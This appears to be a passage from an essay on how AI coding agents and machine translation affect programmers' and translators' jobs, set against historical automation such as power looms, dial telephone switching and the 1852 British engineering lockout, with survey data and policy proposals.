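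Surveys have asked more about use and trust than about loss. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers, 84 per cent used AI tools or planned to, but more distrusted the accuracy of their output (46 per cent) than trusted it (33 per cent). The most common frustration was with answers that were almost right. Sixty-four per cent did not see AI as a threat to their jobs. The survey was open to anyone who wanted to take part. It also came before the strongest agents, so a survey now might give very different answers.

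In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and held 53 interviews, asking more personal questions. The engineers said they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work and were about 50 per cent more productive with it, but most thought they could hand over no more than a fifth of their work completely. Some were sad to give up a skill they had spent decades acquiring. One had expected to miss writing code but found that he had only ever liked what he got out of it, which would put him in Orchard's camp. Others worried about losing the knowledge they needed to check Claude's work, or noticed that junior colleagues now took their questions to Claude.

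The productivity figure should be treated with some caution. In an experiment METR published in 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Agents have improved so much since then that the measured slowdown is out of date, but the experiment still shows that people can be badly wrong about their own speed.

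Anthropic's staff are also an unusual group to survey. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a later report that compared 1,334 of them with a poll of 10,980 American adults. The employees thought AI would be able to do 75 per cent of their work in four years. 爱范儿 gives the corresponding American figure as 28 per cent, though it isn't clear whether that is a share of the work or of the workers. Engineers who believe in the product and own shares in the company are probably calmer than most about AI taking over their tasks.

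Several Amazon engineers told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that managers had raised output targets, become less forgiving about deadlines and encouraged them to use AI to keep up. One said his team was about half the size it had been a year earlier but had to produce roughly as much code. Work on a website feature that once took weeks now had to be done in days. Some engineers compared this to the company's warehouses, where the work became faster and more repetitive when robots began bringing the shelves to the workers. Amazon said it regularly reviewed whether its teams had enough people.

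A handful of interviews can't show how common such targets are, but they fit Hong's argument well, since a programmer who has to produce twice as much has little chance to write the interesting parts by hand. Unlike the printers when the Linotype arrived, the engineers had no union to negotiate the pace. Dash thinks programmers are poorly prepared for this because many have learned to see themselves as future company founders and know very little about earlier labour movements.

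### Translators

Translators have been checking machines' work for several years longer than programmers have. Google moved its free translation service to neural networks in 2016, and the quality improved sharply. Translation agencies increasingly gave translators "post-editing" work, in which they correct a draft produced by software. Large language models have since improved the drafts further.

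Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes's *Lost in Translation* (2025) estimated the effect of Google Translate on translators' jobs by comparing parts of the United States that adopted it at different rates between 2010 and 2023. Where its use grew by one percentage point more, the number of translators grew by about 0.7 points less. In total, about 28,000 more jobs would otherwise have been created over the period. As with young programmers, most of the loss was of people who never entered the occupation. Nearly all of the loss came before chatbots. Places that adopted Google Translate quickly may also have differed from the others in other ways.

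Evidence on pay is weaker. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed about 800 of its members. Of the translators who replied, 36 per cent said they had already lost work to generative AI and 43 per cent said it had reduced their income. Members who had lost work had more reason to answer, and many of the society's translators work on books, a small and untypical part of the translation business.

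The way agencies pay for post-editing helps explain the complaints. They usually pay by the word, at a lower rate than for translation. Suppose a translator charges 10 cents a word and translates 2,500 words a day, earning $250. At 6 cents a word for post-editing, she has to correct about 4,170 words a day to earn the same. She may manage that easily if the draft is good, but a bad draft may take her as long as translating from scratch, and the agency has usually fixed the rate before she sees it. Fillers on a longwall coal face had the same problem when the cutting crew left coal for them to dig out.

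Translators often seem to mind this more than the software. Lucas Nunes Vieira's *Automation anxiety and translators* (2020) examined their blog and online forum posts and found that much of their worry was about low rates and how clients used machine translation. This supports Hong's view of where the trouble comes from. Because so many translators are freelancers, falling demand seldom leads to layoffs. Like the handloom weavers, they can stay in the trade for years while the work pays less and less.

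People translate far more text now that translation is cheaper, but most of it goes straight from the machine to the reader and creates no work for translators. The remaining work is more secure where mistakes have serious consequences, as in contracts and medical documents, or where readers care about style.

Programmers at first seemed to be in a better position than translators. Dandan Qiao, Huaxia Rui and Qian Xiong compared translators and web developers on a large freelancing website in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023). After ChatGPT appeared, translators' work and earnings fell, while web developers' rose. They suggest that AI helps people in an occupation until it passes a certain level of ability, after which further improvement starts to replace them. By their account, AI had already passed that point in translation but not in web development. Their data come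 from the period when AI systems could solve fewer than one in twenty SWE-Bench problems, so the web developers' gains may not have lasted.

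## Whether AI departs from the historical pattern

In the earlier cases, machines usually harmed some workers seriously but left other work for people to do. Those who expect AI to be different point mainly to how fast it is spreading and how many kinds of work it can do. Some also think programmers deserve less sympathy than weavers, because programmers have spent their careers automating other people's jobs.

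### How fast earlier machines spread

Most of the earlier machines took decades to come into wide use.

| Machine | First version | Wide use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power loom | Patented in 1785 | About 100,000 in Britain by 1833 | 48 |
| Dial switching | Invented in 1889 | Half of AT&T's telephones by the late 1930s | Nearly 50 |
| Linotype | At work in a newspaper in 1886 | About 7,500 in the United States and Canada by 1904 | 18 |
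| Electronic computer | ENIAC, 1945 | Half of American workers used a computer at work by about 1997 | About 50 |

By comparison, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, 84 per cent of the developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey said they used AI tools or planned to.

The table exaggerates how much faster coding agents have spread than earlier machines, because the early versions of those machines were often not worth buying. Burgess, in *Technological Change and the 1852 Lock-Out in the British Engineering Industry*, counts only 14,150 power looms in Britain in 1820, but 69,127 in 1829 and about 225,000 by the mid-1840s. The number grew quickly once the loom was clearly faster than a hand weaver. A fairer comparison starts when a machine first does the job about as well as a person. Dial switching reached that point around 1917, and half of AT&T's telephones had it some twenty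 years later. By this measure, coding agents still seem to have spread several times faster, since they could do very little of a programmer's work in 2023.

Speed matters because an occupation can shrink without forcing anyone out only as fast as people leave it anyway. Suppose 100 people work in a trade from age 22 to 62, with their ages evenly spread, so that two or three retire each year. If employers need half as many people in twenty years, they only have to stop hiring. If they need half as many in five years, retirement accounts for only 12 or 13 of the 50 jobs, and more than 35 people have to find other work. Programming grew quickly until recently, so it probably has a smaller share of its people near retirement than this example.

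Slow change also gives young people time to choose another trade. Someone who starts a four-year computing degree today has to guess what employers will want when they graduate. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of tasks AI models can complete would double about thirteen times in those four years.

Slow change protected earlier workers less than the national figures suggest. Dial telephone service took 59 years to spread through AT&T's network, but in any one city it replaced most of the local operators within a few minutes. Young people also did not always foresee a trade's decline. The number of handloom weavers grew by 56,000 during fourteen years in which their pay fell by more than half.

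### Why AT&T took most of a century

AT&T took nearly six decades to replace its local telephone operators with automatic switches, though it seemed ideally placed to automate. It installed its first dial telephones in November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half of its workers were operators. It had plenty of capital and made its own equipment. The technology was not secret either. Almon Strowger had invented an automatic switch in 1889, 30 years before the Norfolk installation.

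Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain the late start by how much else depended on the operators. An operator did more than plug in a cord. She timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing, and helped people who had the wrong number or needed the police. A machine that only connected calls left all of this undone, so AT&T had to do much more than hand out dial telephones and new directories:

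- Callers in large cities had asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits. Engineers put letters on the dial so that people could dial the first three letters of the name.
- Dial and manual exchanges had to be able to pass calls to each other.
- Exchanges needed mechanics to maintain the switches, and sometimes a new building.
- The company had to teach the public to dial, which it did through newspapers, radio and cinemas.
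- Regulators had based telephone rates on the cost of manual service, so AT&T needed their approval for new ones.

Dial's slow spread after 1919 had more to do with the size of towns. An exchange area with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible pairs of callers, while one with 45,000 has more than a billion, about 2,000 times as many. Manual service therefore became more complicated as a city grew, and dial saved the most money in the largest places. A small town had little to gain until the equipment improved or the town grew.

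Growth and automation may also have reinforced each other. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2022), an earlier draft of the same research, reports that residential service grew quickly in places that had converted to dial. AT&T's share of the national market rose from 63 per cent at the start of the dial era to 79 per cent by the early 1930s, though it was also buying up rivals.

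### Whether the same obstacles slow AI

Feigenbaum and Gross think many uses of AI will run into similar trouble. They distinguish between tasks that a machine can take over without disturbing anything else, such as washing clothes, and tasks that interact with many others. Barcode scanners were of limited use to a shop until suppliers printed the codes and the shop had software to track its stock. They also observed that AI had not yet had a sweeping effect on the economy, but they were writing before coding agents existed.

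Much of programming is the second kind of task. A change to a bank's software may involve its lawyers, security staff and call-centre staff, and someone has to check the code. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* cites an analysis of more than 300,000 code changes written by AI. About a quarter of the problems those changes introduced were still there in the latest version examined. Most were signs of untidy design rather than outright faults, but they make the software harder to change later. If a company produces code faster than it can check it, it gains less from AI than the amount of code would suggest.

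In other ways, coding agents are much easier to adopt than dial was. An agent works with the same files, tests and written instructions that programmers already use, so a company doesn't have to replace its customers' equipment first. Company size also matters less, because a two-person firm can rent the same model as a bank. An agent can also do some of the reorganising, such as rewriting an old program so that other agents can work on it, whereas an automatic switch couldn't help print directories. Obstacles like AT&T's will probably delay AI in software by years rather than decades. They may last longer in hospitals and courts, where the law often requires a particular person to take responsibility for a decision.

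### One skill or most of them

Dial telephone exchanges did the work of operators but not of stenographers, so a young woman who would have become an operator could become a stenographer instead. The AI models that write software also translate, draft contracts and keep accounts. A programmer who retrains for other office work may find that the same model can already do much of it.

AI may also learn new work as soon as it appears. Spinning machines created a lot of work for hand weavers, who kept it for decades because automating weaving required inventing a different machine. If AI creates a new kind of office job, companies may be able to give it to an existing model within months.

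The usual reply is that nobody can foresee new work. In a 2015 essay on the history of anxiety about technology, the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued that people have always found it easier to imagine which jobs will disappear than which will replace them. Few telephone operators in 1920, for example, could have predicted programmers. David Autor and three colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. So our inability to name the new jobs of 2050 is very weak evidence that there won't be any.

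This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks people will run out of things they want done, but it is weaker evidence that people will do the new work. New work goes to people only if they do it better or more cheaply than a machine, or if customers prefer a person. In 1820 and 1920 there was little doubt that people would get the new work, because no machine could do more than a few tasks.

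Economists also reply that people could still find work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose computing power is scarce, and an hour of it earns $1,000 designing drugs or $50 keeping accounts. A company would use it to design drugs and pay a person to keep the accounts. The logic is sound, but the job it guarantees may not pay well. As computing power gets cheaper, it becomes worth using for the accounts too, and a bookkeeper can't charge much more than the computing power for the same work would cost.

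How much any of this matters depends on how capable AI becomes. The AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published in November 2026, gives estimates of between 35 and 65 per cent for the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group, which is also behind the "AI 2027" scenario, has long expected faster progress than most people. But in October the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts, in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", and found that even AI experts had expected too little progress. Company leaders, by contrast, had been slightly too optimistic.

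These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and changes in employment could lag well behind, as they did at AT&T. But if the forecasts are roughly right, the earlier cases are a much poorer guide to how much work will be left, because in every one of them people remained better than machines at nearly everything except the automated task.

### The people who built the looms

*Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI* (Goedecke, 2026) rejects the comparison with the weavers for a different reason. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, argues that programmers resemble the mechanics who built the power looms. Software has helped to put typesetting companies, travel agencies and typing pools out of business, and he thinks it undignified for programmers to object to automation only when it reaches them. By 1852, he adds, improved machinery let boys and labourers do the mechanics'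 own work, and the mechanics' protest failed partly because people saw them as hypocrites.

The first part of the story is, if anything, stronger than Goedecke makes it. The early engineering workshops relied on millwrights, who could design a machine, forge its parts and file them to fit. In London in 1813 they earned seven shillings a day, or 42 shillings for a six-day week. The boom in power looms, and later in railways, created more orders for machinery than they could fill by hand. This demand helped lead employers to buy machine tools, such as planing machines that cut metal flat. Burgess quotes the toolmaker Joseph Whitworth's 1856 estimate that planing had reduced the cost of flattening a square foot of cast iron from 12 shillings to a penny. By 1841 employers could undercut the millwrights by paying a labourer 12 to 14 shillings a week to mind a planing machine.

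Burgess's *Trade Union Policy and the 1852 Lock-Out in the British Engineering Industry* traces the dispute to 1851 at Hibbert and Platt of Oldham, which made textile machinery and was one of the largest engineering firms in the world. Its skilled men wanted the firm to end piece-work and regular overtime, and to take "illegal men", who had not served an apprenticeship, off the machines. In May the firm agreed to all of this, with a deadline of Christmas for taking the illegal men off the machines.

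Meanwhile, the new national union, the Amalgamated Society of Engineers, started its own campaign against piece-work and overtime. The campaign did not call for the dismissal of the "illegal men", but the employers told the public that this was an official demand. When union members refused overtime in January 1852, employers in London and Lancashire closed their works, putting about 10,000 unapprenticed workers and some 4,000 to 5,000 skilled men out of work. The union couldn't afford to support them all, and by April the men were returning to work on the employers' terms, which included a promise to leave the union. During the lockout, the engineer James Nasmyth installed more automatic machines and promoted labourers to run them.

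*The Times* called the engineers' complaint "merely the cry of the handloom weavers", as Goedecke says, but its point was that resistance was useless. Burgess blames the union's defeat on a shortage of money and a plentiful supply of other workers. He also thinks public opinion hurt the union, mainly because many people agreed with the employers that owners could do as they liked with their own property. Historians have disagreed about how far the dispute was over unskilled labour, which *The Origins of the 1852 Lock-Out in the British Engineering Industry Reconsidered* (1978) calls a "bone of contention".

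Saying that the mechanics were "automated away" is also misleading. Their union was nearly bankrupt in 1852 but had 236 branches by 1861, according to Bishopsgate Institute's *Amalgamated Society of Engineers, Machinists, Millwrights, Smiths and Pattern Makers*. In 1889 its London committee was still sending employers its own rules on hours and overtime pay, and *The Amalgamated Society of Engineers 1880* (Weekes, 1970) finds that the union's districts set such rules until another defeat in 1897–98. Lancashire's textile-machinery makers lost control of the work only after 1920 and 1922, according to *Respectable Militants* (Holden, 1987). In 1907 their industry employed about 40,000 men, not all of them skilled, and was the largest branch of British mechanical engineering by output.

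The loom-makers kept their jobs long after they lost their monopoly of skill, because the world kept buying more machinery. That is a more hopeful precedent for programmers than Goedecke suggests, at least if demand for software grows as demand for textile machinery did and people still have a part in making software.

His moral argument doesn't depend on the history. Neon Vagabond's *The loom-maker's luddism* makes much the same case and is harder to dismiss as complacent, since its author trained as a programmer, couldn't find a job in software and now packs meat in a grocery store. Neon Vagabond asks why it was acceptable to automate the filing clerk but not the junior developer, and accuses programmers of presenting the defence of high salaries as a struggle on everyone's behalf.

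Programmers who identify with the Luddites reply that the Luddites were also skilled people who worked with machines, and that they objected to how employers used the machines. This description fits the stocking knitters well, but it fits the croppers less well. An employed programmer also seldom decides what to automate or who keeps the savings. One reader told Goedecke that some software does work no person could have done, and he agreed. He also exempts anyone who has not personally profited from automation.

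That exemption covers many people, including most of the graduates who can't find a first job. Even where the charge of hypocrisy is fair, it has little bearing on what should happen now. If typists and travel agents deserved more help than they got, programmers do too, and a programmer who ignored the typists can still be right to say so.

### Compositors after desktop publishing

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* draws the more comforting comparison with compositors. It predicts that engineers will spend their time deciding what a system should do and judging how well it does it, much as work on printed pages shifted toward design after desktop publishing arrived in the 1980s. It acknowledges that much of the compositors' manual work disappeared, but describes this more as a change in the occupation's position than as the end of a profession.

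An occupation can change position without its existing workers moving with it. The paper doesn't track individual compositors, so it doesn't show how many became designers, what they earned, or how many left printing.

Software engineers may have better prospects of moving up, since many already do some design and checking. But the new work isn't necessarily more pleasant. The same paper reports a survey of professional developers in which 84 per cent felt more productive with AI, both at the start and six months later. Over those six months, the share who thought some aspect of their working experience had got worse rose from 14 to 27 per cent, with concentration suffering in particular.

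### Long-run gains, and who shares them

Historians who stress the long-run benefits of automation have a strong case. Neon Vagabond quotes Eve Fisher's estimate that a medieval shirt took 579 hours to make by hand, 500 of them spinning, or about $4,200 of labor at the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The spinning figure is disputed, but machines clearly made clothing far cheaper. Mokyr and his colleagues concluded in 2015 that fears of lasting mass unemployment had repeatedly proved wrong, though they accepted that the disruption was painful for many workers. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, draws the same encouraging lesson for AI.

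Someone who is 45 when a trade collapses may not live to see the long-run benefits. The handloom weavers of 1820 did not get their old wages back, and cheaper shirts made up for little of the loss. Who owned the machines and who could vote mattered more to them than lower prices did.

Writers who start from this point tend to see the outcome as a choice. Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) presents the Luddites as opponents of factory owners who used machines to break customs and wages, and compares those owners with today's technology companies. Jason Resnikoff's *Labor's End* (2021) argues that managers in American factories and offices after the Second World War used the word "automation" for many changes that in fact made people work harder or faster, and that unions found these changes hard to oppose because they too believed automation was progress. In *The real risk of AI*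 (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), the *Financial Times* journalist Sarah O'Connor also says people still have control over how automation shapes their lives. She doesn't think every job deserves to be mourned. But a Czech subtitle translator told her that the satisfying part of his work was solving problems such as an untranslatable joke, and translators like him feel they are losing the parts they enjoy most.

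The most detailed proposal for steering AI comes from Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skill more valuable by letting people do more. They sort new technology into five kinds:

- It can make workers more productive at what they already do.
- It can make existing machines more productive.
- It can automate tasks.
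- It can let less expert people do expert work.
- It can create new tasks that call for new expertise.

Only the last is clearly good for workers, in their view. The fourth, for instance, helps beginners but makes an expert's knowledge less scarce.

They expect AI to be better at helping experts than at replacing them. They argue, in a passage quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, that a tool working on its own has to be almost flawless, whereas a stethoscope is useful to a doctor even if it sometimes misleads. That standard for automation seems too high. AT&T began to recommend dial switching when the machine matched operators on speed and errors and looked cheaper in large cities. Employers will probably also judge AI against the people it would replace, and METR's results show how quickly the models are improving.

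Acemoglu and colleagues' case for government action doesn't depend on that prediction. They argue that companies will invest too little in pro-worker AI because their incentives favour replacing people, and because the industry has come to regard automation as the goal. Their nine suggestions include legal protection for workers' expertise and changes to the tax system, which treats spending on machinery more generously than spending on training. They cite a 2009 American law as evidence that governments can steer technology. It used payments and penalties to encourage hospitals to adopt electronic records, and the proportion using them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than a decade. But this shows that governments can speed up the adoption of a technology, which is easier than making sure it helps the people who use it.

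The economist Joshua Gans raises a more basic objection in *wtf is pro worker ai*. He shares the aim of more equal outcomes but complains that even after reading the paper, he doesn't know what pro-worker AI is. Typesetting shows why the term is hard to define. Page-layout software made designers' skills more valuable and typesetters' skills nearly worthless, so whether it was pro-worker depends on which workers are meant. A coding agent that lets a salesman build his own software raises the same problem.

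Historians at Johns Hopkins University have pointed out that university graduates have not been at risk from automation before. Earlier machines mostly threatened people who worked with their hands or did routine clerical work, and computers generally raised the demand for graduates. The nearest exception is the human computers, many of whom had degrees, but there were only a few thousand of them, and most were women whom employers did not treat as professionals. Graduates have more savings and political influence than the handloom weavers had, but many borrowed heavily for their education because, for several generations, the standard advice for avoiding replacement by machines had been to get a degree.
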